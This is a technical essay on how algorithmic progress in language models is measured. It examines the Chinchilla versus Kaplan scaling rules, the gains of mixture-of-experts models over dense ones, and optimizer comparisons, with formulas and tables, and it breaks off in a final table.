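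The change from LSTM to Transformer replaces one straight line on logarithmic axes with a steeper one. Here, the best split gives a straight line, but Kaplan's rule gives a curve that is steeper than the line at small budgets, touches it near 6 × 10^18 FLOP and then flattens. The best split can't be worse than any other, so the gain never falls below 1. At very large budgets, the gain slowly approaches a power law proportional to C^0.51. Gundlach and colleagues offer that power law as a shortcut for budgets above roughly 10^23 FLOP, but at 10^24 it gives a gain of 9.5 instead of 18. The shortcut omits the parameter term, which is still 9% of the reducible loss at that budget, and raising the loss to the power of 6.5 turns that omission into a factor of almost two.

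A researcher who compared the two rules at 10^19 FLOP would have found no gain. By the formula, the loss differs by only about 0.002, while Kaplan's team estimated that changing the random seed shifts it by about 0.02. Small runs were still enough to correct the rule. Porian and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla exponent from runs of no more than 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP by tracking how the best model size changed with the compute budget.

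M(C) holds the budget of the older method fixed. If we instead start from a run of 10^24 FLOP with the best split, a developer following Kaplan's rule would need about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to match it, a 160-fold gain.

### Did developers follow Kaplan's rule?

The calculation applies to real models only if their developers had been using Kaplan's rule, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they often don't know what recipe developers used. Published parameter and token counts allow a check, so the table below compares four models with Kaplan's rule at the same compute. The first two gains use the constants above, and the last uses a later refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. All the gains are approximate because the constants come from DeepMind's own text and training recipe.

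| Model | Parameters and tokens (billions) | Kaplan's rule (billions) | Gain over Kaplan's rule | Gain over actual split | Gain over actual split, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 and 168 | 281 and 81 | 8 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 and 300 | 513 and 102 | 11 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 and 300 | 723 and 115 | 13 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 and 270 | 1,070 and 133 | 17 | 6.3 | 2.9 |

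All four models were too large for their budgets, as Hoffmann and colleagues argued, but they were at most about half the size Kaplan's rule recommends. The correction was therefore equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of about 3 to 6 for these models, compared with 8 to 17 if their sizes had been set by the rule.

Developers seem to have had a simpler habit of training on about 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3 and lists eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. With the original constants, the gain from the best split is 3.4 for the smallest of these models, about 1.0 for the one with 6.7 billion parameters and 3.0 for the largest. The gap again closes and then widens as compute grows, but it closes near 10^22 FLOP instead of 10^19. For a developer who had always used 300 billion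 tokens, the gain at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have been close to 1, not the 3.7 that Gundlach and colleagues count.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study behind the estimate that required compute halves every eight months, describes GPT-3 and PaLM as close to Kaplan's recommendation, at about 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per parameter. But Kaplan's rule, as Gundlach and colleagues write it, gives only 0.2 tokens per parameter at GPT-3's budget. The 2024 study estimates that the gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's is 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of PaLM, while M(C) gives about 26 at PaLM's budget. The methods differ, since the 2024 study used Kaplan's own loss formula for Kaplan's rule and Hoffmann's for the other, while Gundlach and colleagues use Hoffmann's for both.

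Developers haven't always followed the Chinchilla rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that some deliberately train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because it will be cheaper to run. This choice makes training somewhat less efficient, so it appears as a loss in a comparison based only on training compute.

### How much the constants matter

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found errors in the constants that M(C) depends on. They reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's data points from a published chart and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. One cause was rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the lead authors confirmed. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter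 at Chinchilla's scale, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The refit gives about 20, in line with Hoffmann's other two methods.

Kaplan's rule can be read in more than one way. Its C is the compute needed when training with very small batches. Training at the batch size that Kaplan's team recommended takes about twice as much, so a run's actual compute should be halved before applying the rule. Hoffmann and colleagues' figure for Kaplan's recommendation at 10^21 FLOP, 4.68 billion parameters, matches the result with halving. M(C) omits this step and gives 7.7 billion. The next table recalculates the gain with each change.

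| Version of the calculation | 10^16 | 10^19 | 10^22 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded constants (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 18 |
| Unrounded constants | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 13 |
| Refitted constants (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Refitted constants, Kaplan's rule adjusted for batch size | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |

Every version shows almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP and a growing gain above that, but the gain at 10^24 FLOP ranges from about 4 to 18. The evidence that the gain grows with compute is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how large it becomes.

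Later work mostly supports the Chinchilla rule. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately altered the parameter counts behind the original analysis and found that its main results held even when the changes were sizeable. The best ratio of tokens to parameters was most sensitive to additive or systematic errors, such as leaving out the embeddings, as Kaplan's team did.

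The fitted constants are harder to carry over to other models. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training and curve fitting can change a study's conclusions. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) stresses that a fit holds only for one family of models, one dataset and one training recipe. Bryant and Liu fitted the Chinchilla formula to the cheaper runs in Hoffmann's data and predicted the most expensive ones with a typical error of 2.3% of the total loss. At 10^24 FLOP, an error of that size would be about a fifth of the reducible loss, equivalent to a factor of about three in compute. Some of it would cancel in M(C), which compares two points on the same fitted surface, but the points are far apart. One is a model with over a trillion parameters and less than one training token per parameter, a combination that Hoffmann's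 team never trained.

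## Mixture-of-experts models measured against different baselines

A mixture-of-experts model has many more parameters than it uses on any one token, so developers can enlarge it without a matching increase in compute. Published estimates of its compute-equivalent gain over an ordinary Transformer range from less than 2 to more than 40. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2 and use it to show that the same sequence of models can improve rapidly against one reference algorithm and not at all against another.

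### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In an ordinary (dense) Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. Most of them are in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after the attention step. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router. For each token, the router scores every expert, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds their outputs, weighted by score. The other experts don't process that token. Without a correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a small group of experts, so developers add a mechanism that distributes tokens more evenly.

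Training compute depends on the active parameters, those that process a given token. The approximation C ≈ 6ND still works if N counts only these. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters and the memory needed to hold them, but hardly changes the compute.

The activation ratio is the share of experts that are active for each token. Tian, Chen and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta at Ant Group for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). The model has 384 experts in each layer. Each token goes to 12 of them and to one shared expert that processes every token, so the activation ratio is 13/385, or 3.4%. The model has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active.

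Granularity describes how finely a layer is divided into experts. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. At a granularity of 8, each expert is an eighth as wide, and the router picks eight of them to keep the compute the same. Tian and colleagues' definition gives half this number, so their granularity of 12 means each expert is 1/24 as wide as an ordinary layer.

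### Estimates from 2-fold to 40-fold

Gundlach and colleagues trained no mixture-of-experts models and took their figure of at most 2 from earlier comparisons, as a conservative bound. Those comparisons differ a good deal, and one is a study of image models. Another, *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025), tests whether a mixture model can beat a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Such a dense model is a much harder baseline than one with the same number of active parameters, because it uses its full capacity on every token.

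Other comparisons gave larger gains. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) found that, at fairly modest compute budgets, mixture models matched dense models trained with almost four times as much compute, measured by performance on language tasks rather than loss. *OLMoE* (2024) compared a mixture model with a dense model, each with 1.3 billion active parameters. The mixture model reached the dense model's final performance with about a third of the FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues discount this result because it isn't a controlled comparison at equal compute. The dense model's size was also fixed in advance, so it may not have been the best dense model for its compute budget.

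Tian and colleagues predict a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP. Krajewski and colleagues estimate that a mixture model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense one trained with 20 times as much, and that the gain exceeds 40-fold above 10^25 FLOP. Both studies find that the gain grows with compute. An earlier DeepMind study, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022), found that the gain shrinks as compute increases.

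| Study | Gain over dense | Budget | Dense baseline | Design and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | At most about 2 | Assumed equal at all budgets | Varies between the studies cited | No new experiments |
| *OLMoE* | About 3 | One pair of models | Same active parameters | 8 of 64 experts active |
| Tian and colleagues | Over 7 | 10^22 FLOP | Dense models with their own tuned settings | 3.1% active, granularity 12, settings tuned to budget |
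| Krajewski and colleagues | 20, rising above 40 | 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP | Compute-optimal dense model | 1 in 64 active, granularity chosen for each budget |
| Clark and colleagues | About 10, falling to 1 | 130 billion tokens at every model size | Same number of tokens | One expert active per routed layer |

### The efficiency-leverage formula

Tian and colleagues call the compute-equivalent gain of a mixture model over a dense one "efficiency leverage" (EL). To estimate it, they trained over 300 models and first worked out, separately for dense and mixture models, how the best learning rate, batch size and split between model size and data change with compute. At 10^22 FLOP, their rules give a mixture model about 320 billion tokens and a dense model about 180 billion, so the mixture model uses correspondingly less compute per token.

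They then varied one feature of the mixture at a time. With compute per token held constant, loss fell steadily as the activation ratio went down to 0.8%, the lowest they tried. Finer experts helped only up to a point, with the best granularity at around 12. Their combined formula is

EL = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761·log C + 0.0167·(log G)² − 0.117·log G)

where C is the compute budget, G is the granularity and Â is the activation ratio plus about 0.016. That small addition keeps the gain finite as the activation ratio approaches zero. Logarithms to base 10 for C and base 2 for G reproduce the published prediction. For an activation ratio of 3.1%, a granularity of 12 and 10^22 FLOP, Â is 0.047 and the exponent is −0.65, which gives a gain of 7.2.

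The compute term makes the exponent more negative as the budget grows, which increases the gain because Â is less than 1. For this design, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.26. The next table applies the formula to three designs, using Tian's definition of granularity.

| Design | 10^18 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% active, granularity 4 (as in OLMoE) | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
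| 3.1% active, granularity 12 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 1.6% active, granularity 8 (close to Krajewski's design) | 3.2 | 5.5 | 9.2 |

Gains of 2x, 3x and 7x can therefore all be correct for different designs and compute budgets. A modestly sparse model in a small experiment gives about 2x, and the formula comes close to the 3x gain in OLMoE, which was not used to fit it.

The last column is an extrapolation, because the design experiments used at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP. To test the prediction, Tian and colleagues trained the mixture-of-experts model Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses were within 0.01 of each other, and Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model. Because both models saw the same text, the ratio of their compute is the ratio of their active parameters, about 7.2.

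This is good evidence for a large gain at that scale, but it isn't quite a measure of the compute-equivalent gain, because both models were far smaller than the best size for their compute. By the Chinchilla formula, a loss difference of 0.01 at this level corresponds to nearly 20% of the compute. One pair of models also can't show how fast the gain grows.

### Why the estimates disagree

The shrinking gain that Clark and colleagues found comes largely from a decision to train every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. They fitted the loss L to the number of active parameters N and the number of experts E:

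log L = a·log N + b·log Ê + c·log N·log Ê + d

where Ê is a version of E that levels off at very large and very small numbers. Both a and b are negative, so more parameters and more experts lower the loss. The coefficient c is positive, so the benefit of adding experts shrinks as the model grows. The fit gives the size of the dense model that would match each mixture model. Dividing that size by N gives the compute gain, because both models see the same number of tokens. The figures below use the coefficients for the best of their three routing methods, with 128 experts.

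| Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Gain over dense |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 26,000 | 10 |
| 1.3 billion | 100 | 3.6 |
| 70 billion | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 937 billion | 0.14 | 1 |

For the other two routing methods, the gain disappears at 85 and 83 billion parameters. All three cutoffs are extrapolations, since the largest model in the study had 200 billion parameters, including inactive ones. Clark and colleagues warned that the cutoffs depend heavily on the number of tokens and would probably rise with longer training.

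The larger models in this comparison were trained on far too little text (second column). Krajewski et al. and Tian et al. both attribute the shrinking gain to this. Mixture models need more training data than dense ones to reach their best performance, so a fixed supply of text puts them at a growing disadvantage as models get larger.

An experiment by Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, supports that explanation with results from small models. In over 2,000 runs, they compared dense and mixture models with the same number of active parameters. Even poorly configured mixtures often beat the dense models at 50 million active parameters and above, but no configuration did at 10 or 20 million. When they trained these two smaller sizes on 20 and 5 times as much data, respectively, the results resembled those at 50 million.

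Small mixture models did very well in Clark's experiment but badly in this one. In both, they did better with plenty of text for their size. If data and model size grow together, as they do in compute-optimal training, the evidence suggests that the gain grows with compute, at least from small to moderate budgets.

The gap between Tian's and Krajewski's estimates is harder to explain. Tian and colleagues give three reasons: the different definitions of granularity, Krajewski's sparser models, and Krajewski's use of the same training settings at every scale. The first two explain little of the gap, because a design close to Krajewski's should give a gain of 5.5 at 10^20 FLOP by Tian's formula, not Krajewski's 20. If the formula is right, differences in tuning, data and curve fitting have to explain the remaining factor of almost four. A dense baseline with poorly chosen settings would inflate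 the gain, as the badly trained PaLM models did for chain-of-thought prompting.

Krajewski's figures also rest on smaller training runs than the parameter counts suggest. The study's largest mixture models had 3.7 billion parameters, but fewer than 100 million were active, so even the longest run used less than 10^20 FLOP. The gain of 40 is therefore an extrapolation by more than five orders of magnitude. The printed coefficients give about 19 for the estimate of 20, but at 5 × 10^25 FLOP they give 28 instead of more than 40. Rounding in the third decimal place of the exponents is enough to explain this difference, so the larger figure is fragile.

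The irreducible loss is another reason to be cautious about this fit. Krajewski and colleagues estimated it at 0.47, compared with 1.68 to 2.01 in the studies that Gundlach and colleagues list. Different text and tokenizers can shift this value, but the fit predicts a loss of 1.37 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below that entire range. If the true irreducible loss is anywhere near that range, the curves must flatten long before that budget, and the fit can't be used to estimate the gain there.

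Counting FLOP also overstates how much training time mixture models save. In the OLMoE comparison, the mixture model processed 23,600 tokens per second on each chip and the dense model 37,500, because the experts take up extra memory. A threefold saving in FLOP was therefore only a 1.9-fold saving in time. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a scaling law at Amazon in which sparser models were better at a fixed FLOP budget, up to the sparsest they studied, with 98.5% of parameters inactive. When they fixed the hardware and the training time instead, a less sparse model was better, with a loss 0.031 lower.

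Reporting a gain as the fraction of compute saved, as *SMELT* (2026) does for a related design, can hide how far estimates disagree. On that scale, Tian's 7.2-fold gain is 86% and Krajewski's 20-fold gain is 95%.

### 63% a year or no progress at all

To show how much the reference matters, Gundlach and colleagues consider a sequence of Modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. Training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, while the design stays the same. The efficiency gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against a dense Transformer.

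The first figure comes from the gap between the two scaling exponents. In the published fits, the gain over the LSTM is proportional to the newer model's compute budget raised to the power of 0.39, so increasing that budget 4.1-fold raises the gain by 73%. If the LSTM's budget grows 4.1-fold instead, the gain rises by 48%. The published 63% is between these two figures, and the argument doesn't depend on which is right.

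The next table shows such a sequence, starting from the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and using the published exponents. The middle columns are based on an assumed constant gain of 2 over dense models, and the last column uses Tian's formula for an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over LSTM | Gain over dense, if constant | Gain over dense, by Tian's formula |
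|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9,400 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 5.3 × 10^22 | 16,000 | 2 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 28,000 | 2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 9.0 × 10^23 | 49,000 | 2 | 11.4 |

This matches the pattern of the hypothetical method Q, whose gain over the LSTM grows about fivefold in three years although nobody invents anything after year 0. The increase is real in that an LSTM would need more and more compute to match the newest model, but no developer was going to train such an LSTM. A developer already using this design gets no improvement between year 0 and year 3 at the same budget.

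Against a third reference, Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule, the formula M(C) for correcting the split between parameters and data gives 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and 5.8 at 5.3 × 10^22. If the budget of the Kaplan-style model grows 4.1-fold in the first year, the same sequence therefore appears to improve by about 58% that year. Here too, this apparent improvement comes entirely from a correction that developers made once.

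The figure of 0% follows from the assumption that mixture models have a constant twofold gain. Forethought disputes this assumption, arguing from the work of Tian and Krajewski that the gain is probably above 2 and clearly grows with compute. In the last column of the table, it grows by 15% a year. Krajewski's estimates, which rise from 20 at 10^20 FLOP to 40 at 10^25, imply growth of about 9% a year. The study with the higher gain thus has the lower growth rate, so a larger gain does not imply a stronger dependence on scale.

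If the gain over dense models grows as Tian's formula predicts, progress against the LSTM would also be faster, at about 111% a year instead of 73%. Clark's result implies that the gain over dense models would instead fall by roughly 24% a year if developers put all the extra compute into larger models and kept the text at 130 billion tokens.

There is also a theoretical case for a constant gain. In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) derives an upper bound on the error of a mixture-of-experts model, with separate terms for too few active parameters, too little data, and the number of ways to route the tokens. Apart from the routing term, the bound falls at the same rate as the bound for a dense model with the same number of active parameters. If actual errors followed these bounds, experts would lower the error curve without making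 it steeper.

But these are worst-case bounds for an idealised model and squared error, and a real model can do better than its bound. Zoubeirou a Mayaki calls the results a conservative baseline and says that experts may specialise in ways the theory leaves out. The proof therefore doesn't conflict with Tian's measurements. For models whose data and settings are scaled with their compute budget, the better-supported assumption is that the gain grows with the budget, although the rate is uncertain and no study has measured it at today's largest budgets.

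Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer recipes for scaling the number of experts may depend on scale, but place them outside the period they study, which ends in 2023. Replacing their 0% with 9% or 15% weakens the contrast, but the same models still seem to progress several times faster when measured against the LSTM than against the dense Transformer.

"Mixture of experts" covers many algorithms, so design changes also complicate the measurement. In Tian's formula, lowering the activation ratio from 3.1% to 0.8% raises the gain at 10^22 FLOP from 7.2 to about 11. That increase would be new algorithmic progress, because it requires no extra compute. A record of actual models would combine the effects of such design changes and larger compute budgets, and comparing the models with a single dense baseline couldn't separate the two.

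### When gains can be multiplied

The LSTM column in the table starts at 9,400. The dense Transformer's gain over the LSTM at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is about 3,600, and multiplying it by the assumed gain of 2 from experts gives about 7,200. The table's figure is higher because the two gains apply at different points on the curves.

Multiplication is exact when all the models reach the same loss. Suppose an LSTM needs compute C₁ to reach a certain loss, a dense Transformer needs C₂ and a mixture model needs C₃. Then

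C₁/C₃ = (C₁/C₂) × (C₂/C₃)

whatever the shapes of the curves. In the example, a mixture model with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP matches a dense model with 2.6 × 10^22. The gain over the LSTM at that larger dense budget is about 4,700, and 4,700 × 2 is 9,400.

At a stated budget, each step has to be evaluated at the budget that the previous step leaves. The definition of the CEG function gives the rule. Let f be the function from the LSTM to the dense Transformer, and g the function from the dense Transformer to the mixture model. An LSTM run of C is equivalent to a dense run of C/f(C), so the combined function is

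h(C) = f(C) · g(C/f(C))

and not f(C) · g(C). The two agree if g is constant, but if g grows with compute, the simple product is too large.

A Modern Transformer needs 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a gain of 365. At a dense budget of 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, Tian's formula gives a further gain of 3.6 from using a mixture-of-experts model, so the combined gain is about 1,300. Applying the formula at a dense budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead would give a further gain of 6.2 and overstate the combined gain as 2,300.

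Starting from the newest model reverses the error, so multiplying gains measured at the same budget understates the combined gain. By Tian's formula, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP has a gain of 7.4, so it matches a dense model trained with 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP. At that larger budget, the dense model's gain over the LSTM is about 7,800, which makes the combined gain about 58,000. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the dense model's gain is only 3,600, and multiplying it by 7.4 gives about 27,000.

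The rule also requires the gain from experts to be measured on the same dense Transformer that the first step ends with, because improvements can overlap. These examples break that condition by combining Tian's formula with Gundlach's exponents, since the two studies used different data, model sizes and tuning. The examples show how large the error from careless multiplication can be, but their totals aren't reliable estimates of progress.

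### The precedent in classical algorithms

The benefit of a better algorithm can depend on the size of the problem. A simple way to sort a list of n items is to compare every item with every other, which takes about n² steps. Merge sort splits the list into halves, sorts each half and combines them, which takes about n·log₂ n steps. Ignoring constant factors, merge sort is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million. If each merge sort step took ten times as long as a step of the simple method, merge sort would be slower for lists of fewer than about 59 items.

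Suppose a company switches to merge sort once, when its list has a million entries, and the list then doubles in length every year. The speedup over the old method grows by about 90% in the first year, but there is no gain relative to merge sort. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, who also co-authored Gundlach's study, documented this dependence on problem size for classical algorithms in 2021.

In the sorting example, mathematicians can prove how the number of steps grows with the length of the list, so the same formula gives the speedup for a thousand items and for a billion. The exponents for language models come from fitted curves, so they don't guarantee the speedup at scales outside the fitted data.

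## Optimizers and other components: small gains that shrink or overlap

Developers also improve Transformers by replacing individual components, such as the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training). Each replacement usually saves less than half the compute. Researchers often assume they can measure these gains on a small model, multiply them together and apply the result to a large one. Comparisons of optimizers suggest that a gain measured at one scale may not hold at another, and experiments that remove several components at once suggest that the gains may not multiply.

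### How optimizers differ

Each training step produces a gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each parameter against its gradient, in proportion to the gradient's size. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter w: one of the gradient, m, and one of the squared gradient, v. Its update is

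w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives parameters with small gradients steps about as large as those with big ones. The last term, called weight decay, shrinks every parameter a little at each step, and λ sets its strength.

AdamW handles each parameter separately, although most of a Transformer's parameters belong to matrices. Matrix-based optimizers use that structure. Muon averages the gradients for a whole matrix, splits the result into independent directions, and gives them all the same strength, so that a few dominant directions no longer control the update. SOAP rotates the gradient into coordinates suited to the matrix and applies Adam's rule there. The extra arithmetic can add less than 10% to a training step, so most comparisons count only tokens or the model's own FLOP. *Tune the Baseline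 First* (Xin, 2026) lists Microsoft's 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2 among the models trained with Muon.

### A weak baseline and a falling gain

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers. Earlier papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times for many of them. The models had 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, which is one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio. For each model size, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the number of training tokens. An optimizer's speedup is its compute-equivalent gain over AdamW at that size, counted in tokens.

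Much of the claimed advantage came from poor settings for AdamW. Many earlier papers took these settings from the GPT-3 recipe. On a model of about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. An optimizer no better than a well-tuned AdamW could therefore have appeared twice as fast. Giving two optimizers the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, another optimizer in the study.

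Wen and colleagues instead tuned each optimizer separately, repeatedly varying one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as this stronger AdamW baseline, and the fastest were all matrix-based.

The gain also fell as the models grew, from as much as 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A weak baseline could explain this fall only if the quality of the tuning also changed with size. Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters and the Chinchilla ratio. If so, Muon's advantage would disappear in large runs, whereas the Transformer's grows with scale.

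At a fixed model size, however, the gains of Muon, SOAP and a third matrix-based optimizer, Kron, grew with the amount of data. Muon was the best of the three at low ratios of data to parameters, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla ratio. An optimizer's gain at a given compute budget therefore also depends on this ratio, since a large model trained on little data and a small one trained on a lot can use the same compute.

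### Two benchmarks with different winners

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) reports a similar comparison with a different ranking. They trained 2,900 models, the largest with 720 million parameters. At that size the best optimizers were AdEMAMix, which adds a slower running average to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces noise in the gradients. Both beat the matrix-based methods.

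Differences in tuning explain the disagreement between the two benchmarks more plausibly than differences in batch size, the amount of text behind each update. Wen and colleagues found that the best learning rates for their 520-million-parameter models were 0.004 to 0.008, several times higher than the 0.001 to 0.002 that Semenov and colleagues used in their large runs. Wen and colleagues suggest that batch size explains much of the disagreement. Their runs used batches of at least 0.4 million tokens, while the most thoroughly tuned runs of Semenov and colleagues used about 0.02 and 0.1 million. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favour methods that reduce noise, such as MARS. But MARS did poorly with small batches and improved when Semenov and colleagues enlarged them.

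The evidence on longer training is mixed too. In the small-batch runs of Semenov and colleagues, AdamW narrowed the gap with SOAP and a version of Muon as training went on. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports roughly constant advantages over AdamW of 1.4 to 1.7 for Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 for SOAP at most training lengths. In the same experiments, the optimizer ADANA started behind Muon but caught up as training got longer.

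### Does the gain survive better scaling of the settings?

The strongest challenge to the shrinking gain comes from Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They argue that the best settings change with model size differently for each optimizer. In a wider model, each output sums more terms, so adjusting every parameter by the same amount has a larger effect. AdamW's learning rate should therefore be proportional to 1/width. Muon already controls the overall strength of its update, so its learning rate for the Transformer's internal matrices can stay the same as width increases.

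This difference matters because of weight decay, which shrinks parameters by a fraction η·λ at each step. Qiu and colleagues found that this fraction should fall as 1/width for every optimizer they tested. With AdamW, it does so even when λ is fixed, because η falls as width grows, but with Muon η stays the same, so a developer who leaves λ unchanged applies too much decay to larger models.

When learning rate and weight decay were both scaled by these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo (from which SOAP was developed) kept a gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the settings stayed constant as the models grew, the gain quickly disappeared. When Muon's learning rate and weight decay both fell as 1/width, the rule that suits AdamW, its gain at 1.4 billion parameters was below 1.1. Small errors in the settings matter this much because, as Qiu and colleagues calculate,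 a 2% change in loss is equivalent to a 40% change in compute when the scaling exponent is 0.05.

This could explain the earlier decline. As their models grew, Wen and colleagues re-tuned the weight decay for AdamW but only the learning rate for Muon, because their search on smaller models had found no need to change Muon's decay. They extrapolated the settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models from smaller ones, and ran a full search to check them only for AdamW. The extrapolated AdamW settings came within 0.003 of the best loss, which is about 2% of the compute by the conversion above, but the error for Muon could have been larger.

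*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, supports this explanation. It replaces weight decay with a method called Hyperball. Modern Transformers rescale the numbers that pass between layers, so multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant often has little effect on the output, which depends mainly on the matrix's direction. Weight decay affects how fast that direction changes because it shrinks the matrix, and a given update turns a small matrix more than a large one. Hyperball fixes the size of each matrix and each update, so the learning rate directly controls how fast the direction changes.

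At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again gained about 10% over AdamW, while Muon with Hyperball gained 20% to 30%, and more in longer runs. An eight-billion-parameter model trained using Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW. The researchers chose the settings at both sizes by hand, so the AdamW baselines may be weak.

Hyperball also improves Adam, so the gain from Muon with Hyperball is smaller when the reference is Adam with Hyperball. In a public speed contest with a fixed model and dataset, AdamW took 5,625 steps to reach a loss of about 3.28, and Muon with Hyperball took 3,325, a 1.7-fold gain. Adam with Hyperball reached a lower loss than either in 4,875 steps, so the gain over that reference is less than 1.5-fold.

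Muon with constant weight decay and Muon with scaled weight decay are best treated as two algorithms with different CEG functions. There is good evidence that the gain shrinks with scale when weight decay is constant, but the evidence is weak when weight decay is scaled, at least up to about 1.4 billion parameters.

### Fitting a scaling law to each optimizer

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, give another reason to distrust the prediction that Muon will fall behind. They trained over 250 models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted a Chinchilla-style formula separately to each of five optimizers. Leaving out a single run could change the fitted constants drastically. The irreducible loss came out as 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon, although it should depend only on the text. Taken literally, these fits imply that AdamW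 could never reach a loss of 2.0, so Muon's gain would eventually grow without limit. This is the opposite of what the earlier fit predicted at seven billion parameters.

Their solution is to take the constants from AdamW and give every other optimizer two multipliers:

L = A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β + E

Here ρ_N is an optimizer's parameter efficiency and ρ_D is its data efficiency, both equal to 1 for AdamW. A run using the optimizer with N parameters and D tokens matches an AdamW run with ρ_N·N parameters and ρ_D·D tokens, which takes ρ_N·ρ_D times as much compute. This holds for every N and D, including the best pair for each compute budget, so the compute-equivalent gain is ρ_N·ρ_D at every scale.

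Muon's gain is about 1.4 (1.02 × 1.41) on Llama-style models and about 2.0 (0.96 × 2.08) on OLMo-style models. The two families also used different training text, so the difference could come from the architecture or the data. The shared formula more than halved the error in predicting the loss of 1.5-billion-parameter models from smaller ones. But the formula assumes that the gain is constant across scales, so it can't establish that. It also fit Muon's results on the OLMo-style models about 20 times worse than it fit AdamW's, so the gain could still depend somewhat on scale.

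| Study | Parameters | How settings changed with model size | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 130 million to 1.2 billion | Tuned up to 520 million, then extrapolated | Up to 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
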